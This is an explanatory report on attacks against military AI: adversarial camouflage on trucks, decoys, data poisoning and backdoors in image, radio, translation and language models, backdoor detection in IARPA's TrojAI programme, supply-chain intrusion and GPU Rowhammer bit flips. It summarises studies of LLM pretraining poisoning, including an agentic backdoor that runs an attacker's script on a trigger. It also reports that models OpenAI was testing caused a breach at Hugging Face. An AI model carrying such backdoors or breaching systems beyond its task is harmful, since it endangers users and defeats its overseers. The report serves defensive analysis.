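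At the time, Ukraine was sending more medium-range drones against supply routes far behind the front. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* quotes a spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, as saying that Russian forces are "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukrainian developers adapt their systems in response. Outside experts also thought the paint was meant to confuse machine vision, since the stripes make a truck easier for a person to see. The purpose is fairly clear, although Russia has apparently not explained it.

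Nobody has published a detection rate for striped trucks. Newdick writes that their effectiveness "remains to be seen".

*Zebra Trucks*, a report by Chapple for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, quotes experts who thought that vivid patterns could hide vehicles from drones, but only briefly. Their prediction is based on how models learn, and no published trial has tested it on the recognisers that Ukraine uses.

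Only a comparison of the detection software's recall (the share of trucks it detects) on striped and plain trucks would show whether stripes hide trucks from it. Photographs of intact or burnt-out striped trucks would not be enough. A striped truck might survive because no drone flew over it, and a drone might hit one because a person spotted it.

Newdick suggests that the stripes are meant to help while a drone searches for targets by itself, not during its final approach. An operator watching the video could spot a striped truck more easily than a green one. Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that people still fly battlefield drones remotely. However, the American-made Hornet drone can identify possible targets before an operator confirms them, and one operator can supervise several Hornets. An operator watching several screens is more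 likely to miss a truck that the software has not marked.

Stripes, like printed patches, become less effective with distance. A camera with a 90-degree view and an image 640 pixels wide records about 30 centimetres per pixel at 100 metres, so a stripe of that width covers one pixel. At 500 metres, five such stripes merge into one pixel and the truck looks paler. Newdick adds that the paint may not affect infrared cameras, especially at longer wavelengths.

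### Calculated patterns and crude ones

A calculated patch and a coat of zebra stripes exploit different weaknesses in a recognition model. Designers of the patch use a particular model's gradients to find the colours that most increase its error. The stripes make a truck look unlike anything in the training images, so the model's output depends on features it was never trained to interpret. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin describes this as pushing the vehicle "out of distribution".

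Painting stripes requires no model, computer or knowledge of the enemy's software, but the result is unpredictable. In the linear example, suppose the paint changes each pixel by 0.5 instead of 0.02. If the changes are unrelated to the weights, the score typically moves by 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5. This is a quarter of the calculated attack's effect, even though the changes are 25 times as large, and the score is as likely to rise as to fall. Real stripes form a regular pattern, and a real network is not linear, so only a test can show their effect.

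Several experiments compared calculated patterns with uncalculated ones.

| Experiment | Measure | Calculated pattern | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee, digital roof patch | Detector's average precision, 56% without a patch | 6% | 20% with a random pattern |
| Zhu and colleagues, clothing outdoors | Attacks that succeeded | 77% | 23% with random squares |
| Shrestha and colleagues, simulated decals on four detectors | Attacks that succeeded | 3–7% | 1–5% with another decal of the same size |
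| *AdvTiles*, clothing | Attacks that succeeded | Over 90% from most directions | Almost none with ordinary camouflage |

In Woo and Lee's digital test, a random pattern caused about 70% of the total loss of precision. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, between half and nine-tenths of the successes against detectors would have happened with any decal of that size. Crude changes can therefore produce much of the effect, at least against some models, but they can also have no effect, as the result for ordinary camouflage shows.

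In RAND's tests on voice recordings, simple changes to the audio also confused a program more than a calculated attack did. The program identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82% of the time. The calculated attack reduced this to 70%, adding static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate by a tenth, which a listener would not notice, reduced it to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the calculated attack was designed against software that transcribes speech. Even so, an army that wanted to confuse such a program would have little reason to start with the more difficult calculated attack.

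Crude patterns don't work for long once the other side notices them. Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) quotes Humphreys, who expects that developers would need thousands of images of painted vehicles to retrain a classifier, after which the enemy could change the paint. The advantage depends on which side is faster, and retraining usually takes longer than the day or so a crew needs to repaint a truck. But if developers train on many patterns at once, the next one may no longer be unfamiliar to the classifier. They could also train a drone to look for stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield has them.

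### Decoys

A decoy causes a false detection instead of a missed one. Russia has painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels beside the real aircraft, and the outline of a submarine at a naval base. If a decoy looks enough like a bomber, any recognition model may mistake it for one, and so may a person, because the deception does not depend on a flaw in one model.

Decoys can waste people's attention as well as missiles. In RAND's scenario, people review every detection, so many false ones could overwhelm them until they stop trusting the software. RAND's doubts about hiding objects from AI do not extend to decoys, because Zhang and colleagues left decoys out of their experiments for lack of time and resources.

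Flat outlines are probably easy to identify as fakes with a second sensor, because they have no height or warm engines. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would not be enough against advanced algorithms. A convincing decoy would also have to imitate a real aircraft's signals and the daily activity around it. That would make decoys more expensive, when their main appeal is that they cost less than the weapons fired at them.

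### The dispute over feasibility

The National Academies committee concluded in its Finding 5-1 that existing research considers attacks that need unimpeded access to a model, and that such attacks are unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with their usual protections. The committee qualifies this finding in the same chapter. An attack developed on one model can transfer to another, which can make up for a lack of access, and an enemy who manipulates the environment needs no access to the model.

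RAND's experiments suggest that lack of access to the model hinders an attacker less than the loss of image detail at altitude. An attacker who knew nothing about the small image classifier did almost as much damage as one who knew everything. In the outdoor tests, an attacker with full knowledge of the detectors still failed once the drone was high enough. An enemy might obtain a model by capturing a drone, but even a perfect copy would not help if the camera could not record the detail the attack depends on.

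Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that attacks developed in academic research may fail in the real world, and that cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical. That comparison assumes the attacker already has access to the system, which a truck crew does not have.

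*SABER*, a programme description from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, states that attacks of this kind "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". It adds that the US has only a limited ability to assess deployed systems for these weaknesses, so the risks "remain largely unknown". The lack of a demonstration is partly due to limited testing, which the programme is meant to correct by building a specialist red team.

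Nobody has published evidence that the tyres and stripes worked, so they do not refute DARPA's statement. They show that an army at war considers machine vision worth deceiving and can attempt this without mathematics, which fits RAND's view that simple methods would be more attractive. The stripes fit less well with RAND's judgement that a moving vehicle could not carry an effective pattern in its camouflage paint. Russian crews have painted whole trucks, so the painting is practical, but it is still unknown whether a calculated design on that scale would keep working as distance and angle change.

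The doubts about whether these patterns work are best supported for small printed patches viewed by high-flying surveillance aircraft with several sensors. They are weaker for a cheap drone that searches for trucks with one camera from a few hundred metres or less, because a pattern over the whole vehicle covers more pixels and the drone may have no radar to check the camera against. Ukrainian developers could use their own footage to measure the effect of the stripes on Russian vehicles, but they have a good reason not to publish the result, since it would help Russian crews decide whether to keep painting them.

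## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

When Ukrainian developers retrain a model on photographs of striped trucks, they use data that Russian paint crews helped create. The photographs help the developers as long as they show what they seem to show, but an enemy who expects its opponent to train on such pictures could stage them to teach the model something false. This would be a form of poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data so that a model learns what the attacker wants. An analyst can delete a false record from a targeting database, but poisoned data changes a model's weights, and every copy of the model keeps those changes until someone retrains or replaces it.

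### Lower accuracy or a hidden exception

Some poisoning makes a model worse overall. If an attacker labels 3,000 of 10,000 truck pictures "shed", training lowers the recogniser's score for truck-like shapes, and the drone misses more trucks wherever it flies. Testers can detect the drop in recall with pictures that the developers kept out of training, and the National Academies committee counted such tests as a defence against some attacks. The tests can fail if the attacker alters those pictures too.

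A backdoor is harder to notice because it leaves normal accuracy intact. An attacker who wants to hide trucks might choose a black-and-white square on the roof as the trigger. The attacker adds pictures of trucks with this square to the training set and leaves out the boxes that should mark them. Training reduces the error on all the pictures, including these, and produces weights that lower the truck score whenever the square appears.

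Suppose the square lowers the model's confidence score for an ordinary truck from 0.73 to 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the operator sees no box around the truck. Trucks without the square still score 0.73. When testers film 100 ordinary vehicles, the model detects the expected 70, so they approve it. The enemy can wait months before painting the square on its trucks.

Checking the labels would expose this attack, but some attacks work without wrong labels. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method in which no individual training picture looks suspicious. In another method, the attacker does not alter the pictures but mislabels those that contain some ordinary feature, such as a red car, which then acts as the trigger.

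### Too many triggers to try

In principle, testers could find a backdoor by trying every possible trigger. Take a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, each black or white, in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for recognition models. The patch has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns and fits in 222 × 222 = 49,284 positions:

512 × 49,284 = 25,233,408

A computer running 1,000 tests a second would need about seven hours to try all the patches on one picture. If the patches were slightly larger or more varied, the search would be impractical.

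| Patch | Possible triggers | Time for one picture |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3, black and white | 25 million | 7 hours |
| 5 by 5, black and white | 1.6 trillion | 51 years |
| 3 by 3, 256 shades of grey | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10¹⁵ years |

A backdoor may also work only on trucks, or only on some trucks, so testers would have to repeat the search on many pictures. Repeating it on 100 pictures would take a month even for the smallest patch. The trigger could also be a tint over the whole image or a particular arrangement of objects, rather than a patch. The committee called testing against all possible triggers "intractable".

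### Backdoors in vehicle and signal recognition

Physical triggers can work very well on object detectors. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) used natural objects as triggers to hide things from three popular detectors. Across 19 videos with 11,800 frames, the attack succeeded about 100% of the time in most scenes, and it still worked at long distances and extreme camera angles.

That is far better than the printed decals that Shrestha and colleagues simulated, which rarely worked from more than 40 metres up. This is probably because a decal's designer has to exploit what the model has already learned, while a poisoner trains the model to respond to the trigger and can include distant and slanting views in the training data. A small mark on a roof would still be useless against a high-flying aircraft.

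An attack can work with only a small share of poisoned data. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack's success rate rose as the researchers added poisoned samples, then levelled off once these made up about 0.9% of the training data. Detection in ordinary scenes remained stable throughout.

Researchers have also planted backdoors in models for overhead images. According to the survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), the first such experiments targeted models that classified land use and road quality in satellite images. The closest to a military case is *Adversarial attacks on object detection systems* (2023), for which Buhrii built a dataset of armoured vehicles in satellite images, trained a detector on it and then poisoned the detector at several intensities. Buhrii also introduced "regional poisoning", a variant meant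 to be harder to notice.

Models that classify radio signals can also be poisoned. An electronic-warfare unit may use one to recognise a signal's modulation, the way the signal encodes information, which helps identify the transmitter. In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026), poisoning 5% of the training signals made the model classify about 95% of signals containing the trigger as the type the attacker had chosen. The rate stayed above 92% over a wide range of noise levels.

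### How many documents an attacker needs

Systems like Maven use language models to summarise intelligence, and these models learn from enormous amounts of text that anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

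The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The aim was to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training text. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. When the number of poisoned examples was fixed, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

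Training on clean text corrects the backdoor slowly, perhaps because such text hardly ever contains the trigger. Continued clean training did weaken a similar backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test this, with a more dangerous backdoor, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models to carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. When a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic", the model was supposed to download and run a script from the attacker's website. They poisoned only the first stage of training and used clean data in the three later stages.

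The backdoor survived, and the largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests. This measure favors the attacker, because a model that produced the command in only 8% of independent tries would score 93%. The model almost never produced the command without the trigger, and on general ability tests the poisoned models scored 58.5%, against 58.3% for a clean one.

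Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update, worked much better than sample conversations that showed the model obeying it. The conversations scored only 3.2% on the same measure. Ordinary prose is also harder for defenders to filter out.

The poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or roughly 500,000 documents. A single run with only 2,500 documents and a different trigger, a string of rare characters, had a success rate of 1.4%. So the finding that 250 documents are enough applies to a simple behaviour measured before any clean-up. An attacker who wants a finished model to take a specific action may need far more.

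The effect of model size is also unsettled. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor survived better in larger models, with a success rate of 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights and 51.9% at 1.7 billion. But in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), one simple backdoor kept up to 91% of its strength after clean-up training in a model with 0.5 billion weights and only 4% in one with 1.5 billion. The two experiments used different methods to plant the backdoors, so neither supports a general rule.

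### Backdoors that appear after compression

A translation model on a soldier's handheld device has to fit in little memory, so engineers often compress models by rounding their weights, which is called quantization. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different full-size models therefore become the same compressed model, and an attacker can exploit this.

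Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, did so with two models that translate English into Ukrainian. They first trained each model on 2,000 sentence pairs in which "enemy" became "ally" and vice versa. They then calculated how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value. For simple rounding, with w the weight, ŵ its rounded value and s the step, the limits are:

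ŵ − s/2 ≤ w ≤ ŵ + s/2

Finally, they retrained the model on correct translations while keeping every weight within its limits. The full-size model then translated the terms correctly, but compressing it rounded off these changes and restored the malicious version.

| Model | Version | Friend-foe terms inverted | Translation quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | Full size | 0% | 22.9 |
| NLLB-200 | 8-bit | 56% | 17.3 |
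| NLLB-200 | 4-bit | 82% | 17.2 |
| M2M100 | Full size | 0% | 33.4 |
| M2M100 | 8-bit | 83% | 27.1 |
| M2M100 | 4-bit | 85% | 31.3 |

Compressing the model triggers the attack, so the text doesn't need to contain a trigger. The attack is therefore dangerous to an army that tests only the full-size model, but testing the compressed copy would easily reveal it. Even at the lowest rate in the table, the chance that the compressed copy would translate five friend-foe terms correctly is about 0.44⁵, or 2%. The drop in translation quality could also expose the attack.

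The attacker has to guess which compression method the army will use. When the researchers built the M2M100 attack for 8-bit compression and then applied a 4-bit method, the inversion rate fell from 86% to 5%. For NLLB-200 it fell from 84% to 46%.

Dardini and colleagues generated their military messages from templates with a limited vocabulary, which may have made the swap easier to learn. They describe their experiments as "operationally motivated rather than direct measurements on live military systems", and they do not assume that all armed forces skip the second test.

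### The TrojAI programme

An army that buys a finished model may never see its training data. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme to find out whether inspectors could detect a backdoor by examining only the model. From 2020, research teams submitted detection software, and testers ran it on collections of clean and poisoned models that the teams could not see. These included image recognisers, language models and malware detectors.

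One of the two main methods the teams settled on is weight analysis, which looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when inspectors have similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint for this method to detect.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's answers to find a small change that would push many pictures towards one label. The software starts with a picture and uses gradients to search for this change, much as the designer of an adversarial patch does. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the model may contain a backdoor. This avoids trying 25 million patches one by one. Reese and colleagues considered it arguably the most successful method, though it needs a lot of computing.

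The testers scored detectors by the chance that they would rate a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. In one language-model round, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, the top four detectors all scored 1. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the same detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was close to 0.5. But in an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors typically lowered scores by less than 0.05.

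Twelve models are a small sample, but the result matters because an enemy may not need a reliable trigger. A roof marking that hid only half of a convoy's trucks would still help the enemy.

Paint could be a difficult trigger to recover, because a coat of zebra stripes is more like a texture than a patch. In a related competition, contestants tried to reconstruct the triggers in a poisoned image classifier in a form people could recognise. With one TrojAI team's method, 92% of survey participants identified a clownfish patch from a list of eight options, but only 5% identified an elephant-skin texture.

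Clean models also caused false alarms. A model that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake this shortcut for a planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural" trojans. An enemy could exploit one without having poisoned anything, so the detector has still found a real weakness. But if planted backdoors are rare, most alarms will come from ordinary flaws. Suppose one model in 1,000 is poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Only about 2% of the models it flags would be poisoned.

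A detector built for one kind of model often failed on another. The programme did not cover language models with more than about seven billion weights. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model also remains an unsolved problem. The teams could weaken backdoors by retraining the model or deleting parts of it, but they could not show that they had removed them completely.

### Public data, contractors and allies

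The National Academies committee warned that manipulation of open datasets can be hard to detect, even when developers add their own mission data. Developers may also retrain a public model on military images. Reese and colleagues note that a backdoor can survive such retraining, as one of the earliest backdoor experiments showed with traffic signs.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can poison a language model's training data through public discussion pages, so they do not need a website of their own. The paper also presented a way to estimate how much of the poison would survive the filters that developers apply to web text.

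People usually have to label military images, and those people may work for contractors. Souly and colleagues point out that an adversary could infiltrate contractors who supply fine-tuning data, though researchers have studied this less than the poisoning of web pages. A labeller could try to plant a backdoor by not drawing boxes around trucks that carry a certain mark.

Reviewers are more likely to notice an attack that needs many poisoned pictures. If they checked a random 1% of Ukraine's 5 million labelled frames, or 50,000, and 1% of frames contained honest mistakes, they would find about 500 of those mistakes. If 250 poisoned frames were enough, as with the gibberish backdoor, the sample would include only two or three, and they would look like more honest mistakes. If the attack needed 0.9% of the data, as in the umbrella experiment, the sample would include about 450 trucks with the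 same mark and no box. Nobody seems to have established whether poisoning a vehicle detector takes a certain number of frames or a certain share of the data.

Allies can train a shared recogniser through federated learning, in which each country keeps its images secret and shares changes to the model's weights instead. No country can inspect the others' images, so an intruder in one country's network could poison the shared model. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) proposes a defence for radar images that adjusts how much each contribution counts during training. On public images of vehicles and ships, it reduced the success of backdoors more than existing defences did.

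### Retraining on pictures the enemy has staged

An enemy can influence training data without recruiting a labeller or breaking into a network, because drones film whatever the enemy leaves in view. Suppose an army paints a white ring on its burnt-out trucks. The other side's labellers correctly mark these as wrecks, and developers add the pictures to the next training set. If the model learns that a ring means a wreck, the army can then paint rings on working trucks, and the drones may ignore those trucks.

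The trick could easily fail. The model may learn to recognise wrecks by their broken shapes and ignore the ring, and the army does not know which pictures the developers will use or when they will retrain. In the experiments on vehicle and object detectors, researchers put the poisoned data into the training set themselves, so their success rates show what a model can learn from such data but not how often an enemy could get it into the set from outside.

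The committee recommended that the Air Force study the threat from an enemy who cannot break its cyber defences but uses camouflage and concealment to influence training. It also saw an "inherent trade-off" in retraining on data that includes enemy input. Keeping training data separate from operational networks makes manipulation harder but hinders quick updates.

The quick retraining that Schuyler Moore recommended after the tyres appeared on Russian bombers has the same drawback. Updating a model overnight leaves reviewers little time to ask why a new mark appears only on wrecks. Developers could use software to find marks that occur with only one label, then test the new model on working trucks with the same mark before sending it to the drones.

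### The lack of a public case

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an enemy poisoning a fielded military model. Reese and colleagues discuss battlefield deaths as a possible consequence of wider use of AI.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that poisoning has never happened. If a recogniser normally misses 30 of 100 vehicles, nobody has a reason to investigate one more missed truck. To prove poisoning, investigators would need the training data and probably the trigger. An army that found a backdoor would also have good reason to keep it secret.

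An invented example shows how little the silence should change a prior estimate. Suppose the chance that someone has poisoned a fielded model is 10%, and the public would learn of it 20% of the time. After hearing of no case, the estimate should fall only slightly:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8%

If the public would learn of it 90% of the time, the same silence would reduce the estimate to about 1%.

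The lack of reported poisoning attacks could also mean that no enemy has tried one. A crew can repaint a truck in a day to fool a model, but someone who poisons training data may wait months for the model's next version and has no safe way to check whether the trigger works.

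## Intrusion, hardware damage and model theft

An intruder who reaches a trained model can attack it directly, without waiting for the next round of training. They can change its weights, replace the file, shut the model down or copy it, and can often see at once whether they have succeeded. A faulty memory chip can cause some of the same damage by accident.

### Intrusion through the network

A vehicle recogniser at a headquarters depends on many ordinary computers. One server stores the model's weights, another sends out updates, and analysts log in from their own machines. An intruder usually breaks into the least secure machine first, through a stolen password or an unpatched program, and uses that machine's access to reach the next.

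Up to this point, the intrusion is an ordinary attack on a military network, but the intruder's aim may be different. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, attackers are shifting from goals such as gaining higher access to manipulating what an AI component produces. They may slow it down, flood its users with false detections or make it less accurate. For example, an intruder who raises the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 in a settings file makes the software miss more trucks. Operators would notice within seconds if the weights were deleted, but they may attribute these missed detections to the weather.

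Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who heads the Pentagon's cyber defence command, said in September 2026 that over three decades "we have postponed and deferred the sustainment and maintenance of our systems", according to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026). He also said that the number of zero-days, flaws that attackers can exploit before a fix exists, had grown tenfold, but he gave no count, so the figure is hard to check.

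Stanton also argued that AI lets attackers combine flaws that seem insignificant on their own. If a network has 1,000 known flaws and its staff fix the 20 most serious, the remaining 980 form about 480,000 pairs, which is far too many for a person to examine but not for software.

The GAO reviewed 24 Pentagon computer programmes in 2025 and found that two had no cybersecurity risk strategy, according to Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026). The Pentagon's cybersecurity problems predate military AI. Fortune (2016) reported that the Pentagon's test office had repeatedly found weaknesses in WIN-T, an Army battlefield network, and saw a risk to the whole defence network because so many systems were connected.

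### The Next Generation Command and Control prototype

Anduril, Palantir and other companies are building the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control platform (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril said it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's chief information office, signed an internal memo about the NGC2 prototype. Breaking Defense obtained the memo, and Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli's judgement that the platform "exhibits critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance". Reuters' *Battlefield Systems by Palantir, Anduril Panned by Army* quotes another passage: "We cannot control who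 sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Chiulli also wrote that the Army could not verify the software itself, and he wanted the Army to treat the platform as a "very high risk".

These gaps would matter a great deal for an AI component. If the Army can't control who sees what, people who don't need the training images or model settings may be able to view them. If it can't see what users are doing, investigators can't find out who changed a threshold. And if it can't verify the software, a tampered library could be running alongside the model.

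Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said it had already worked with the developer to rank and reduce the vulnerabilities, according to Collins (2025). Anduril said the memo reflected an outdated state of the programme, Stone (2025) reported. Both had an interest in defending the platform, but their answer is plausible because the prototype was only months old. The memo is strong evidence that the early version was insecure, but it describes no break-in, and there is no public sign that an enemy used any of the weaknesses.

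In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead NGC2's shared data layer, the first major contract after the prototype stage, according to Breaking Defense (2026). By August the platform combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it, and that the scans continue afterwards. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

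That answers part of the memo, since the Army can now see at least some of what its software does. But an automatic quarantine can cut soldiers off from a harmless application they may need. At a July exercise in California, some soldiers lost access to parts of the platform because of poor connections, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup.

### Libraries and model files

An attacker can also get in through software that the developers install themselves. Most developers build recognisers with public libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which depend on dozens of smaller packages by other people. In late 2022, a test version of PyTorch needed a package called "torchtriton", which was hosted on a separate index. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the main public index of Python software. The standard installation program gave priority to the main index,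 so it fetched the attacker's package, which collected user names and personal files and sent them out.

Model files can be dangerous too, because some common formats can hold instructions as well as numbers, and the computer carries out those instructions when it loads the file. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public store of AI models, and others turned up a year later. Such a model may still recognise trucks accurately, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the malicious code. Datasets carry a similar risk. In July 2026, a dataset containing malicious code was used to break into Hugging Face's own systems, and OpenAI later said that models it was testing had caused the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

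Many libraries now offer a safe loading mode that refuses to run instructions in a model file, but it doesn't always prevent an attack. When the Keras library added one, it still accepted files in its older format without the protection so that old models would keep working, and an attacker could use that format instead.

A more general defence is a checksum, a short number that software calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the checksum, so a drone unit can compare the checksum of its copy with the one the developers published. With a digital signature, the developers also use a secret key to show that the checksum came from them. Neither method shows that the original model was sound. If someone planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data, the developers will sign the compromised model, and it will pass every later check.

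The Department of Defense (2025) announced in a July memo that it would not buy hardware or software "susceptible to adversarial foreign influence". This policy is easier to apply to a finished drone than to a public software library with contributors in many countries.

### One flipped bit

A checksum on a model's weight file doesn't protect the weights once the computer has copied them into working memory, where changing a single bit can ruin the model.

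Computers often store each weight in 16 bits. One gives the sign, five give the exponent and ten give the fraction:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction / 1,024)

The weight 0.5 has a fraction of 0 and an exponent of 14, which is 01110 in binary:

2^(14 − 15) = 2^−1 = 0.5

If the first of the five exponent bits changes from 0 to 1, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30:

2^(30 − 15) = 2^15 = 32,768

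The damage depends almost entirely on which bit changes.

| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Bottom exponent bit | 1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Bottom fraction bit | 0.5005 |

The linear recogniser from the discussion of patches shows why one bad weight out of thousands is enough to corrupt the result. It took in 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and its weights were about 0.01. The same flip turns one of those weights into about 655. The other 9,999 pixels can together move the score by at most 100, so the brightness of a single pixel now decides whether the recogniser reports a truck. A neural network has many layers, but the huge number passes from one layer to the next and outweighs the other values in much the same way.

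Most weights in a trained network are smaller than 1, so their top exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit makes a weight much larger.

### Rowhammer attacks on graphics processors

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program reads one row very rapidly, charge leaks from the rows beside it. The chip restores the charge in every cell many times a second, but a cell that loses too much charge in between changes its value. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program alter data that it has no permission to access.

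Researchers had used Rowhammer against ordinary computer memory for about a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that it also works on the memory of a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. They attacked four sections of memory on an NVIDIA A6000 for about 30 hours each and flipped only eight bits. Two other GPU models showed no flips.

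Eight bit flips were enough for an attack, and the researchers used four of them against five well-known image recognisers with 16-bit weights. Two of the four were in the top exponent bit, and the table gives the results for one of these.

| Recogniser | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flipped bit |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
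| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

Random guessing among the test's 1,000 labels would be right 0.1% of the time. The two bit flips in the fraction lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points.

The table shows the worst result of 50 attempts on each model, which took about half an hour. Each attempt hit a different weight, and many did little harm. The models had lost an average of 20% of their accuracy after two attempts and more than 99% after eight. The attacker also had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, with error correction switched off. Error correction stores a few extra bits with each block of data, so that the memory can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Many owners leave it off because it slows AI programs, by 3% to 10% in the researchers' tests, and takes up about 6% of the memory.

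In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) later exploited the same weakness to gain access to all of a GPU's memory. They used flipped bits to alter the tables that control which parts of the memory each program may use. They then changed one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, and the accuracy of models that used the library fell from as much as 80% to 0%. The models' weights were unchanged, so a checksum on them would not have detected the attack. The researchers also copied a language model's weights out of memory and took control of the whole computer.

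Error correction would have stopped both attacks, and NVIDIA recommended it. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then found a way to cause 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the first experiment. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes land in the same block. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack crashed the GPU about once an hour. The researchers also used it to gain higher-level access to the system.

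None of these experiments involved a military system. A small drone is an unlikely target because its computer normally runs only its owner's software, and an attacker who had got a program onto it could find easier ways to corrupt the model. Shared servers are more exposed because different users' programs may take turns on one GPU.

### Radiation and faulty chips

Bits also flip without an attacker. When a cosmic ray hits the atmosphere, it produces a shower of particles, and one of these can change the charge in a memory cell. In a 2003 election in Schaerbeek, Belgium, a voting computer recorded 4,096 extra votes for one candidate. That is 2^12, the number of votes one flipped bit in a counter would add. A stray particle became the usual explanation because nobody could find a fault in the software.

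An accidental flip is much less likely to ruin a recogniser than a deliberate one. Take a model with 100 million weights of 16 bits each, which needs 200 megabytes, on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. A random flip has a 1 in 40 chance of hitting the model and then a 1 in 16 chance of hitting a top exponent bit:

1/40 × 1/16 = 1/640

Even then, the affected weight may not matter much. An attacker can try again until it does.

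Error correction also works far better against accidents than against deliberate attacks. Two random particles rarely hit the same small block before the memory repairs the first flip, whereas the GPUThor attack produced thousands of flips. The radiation risk grows with height because there is less air overhead to absorb the particles, so it is a serious design problem for satellites but a small one for a drone flying at 100 metres.

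Reloading a model's weights corrects a random bit flip caused by a particle, but it doesn't repair a faulty chip. A worn memory cell may corrupt the new copy too, and a defective processor can get the same multiplication wrong every time. To check for such a fault, an engineer could run the same model on another computer with the same images. If the errors disappear, the first computer is at fault and retraining the model would not fix it.

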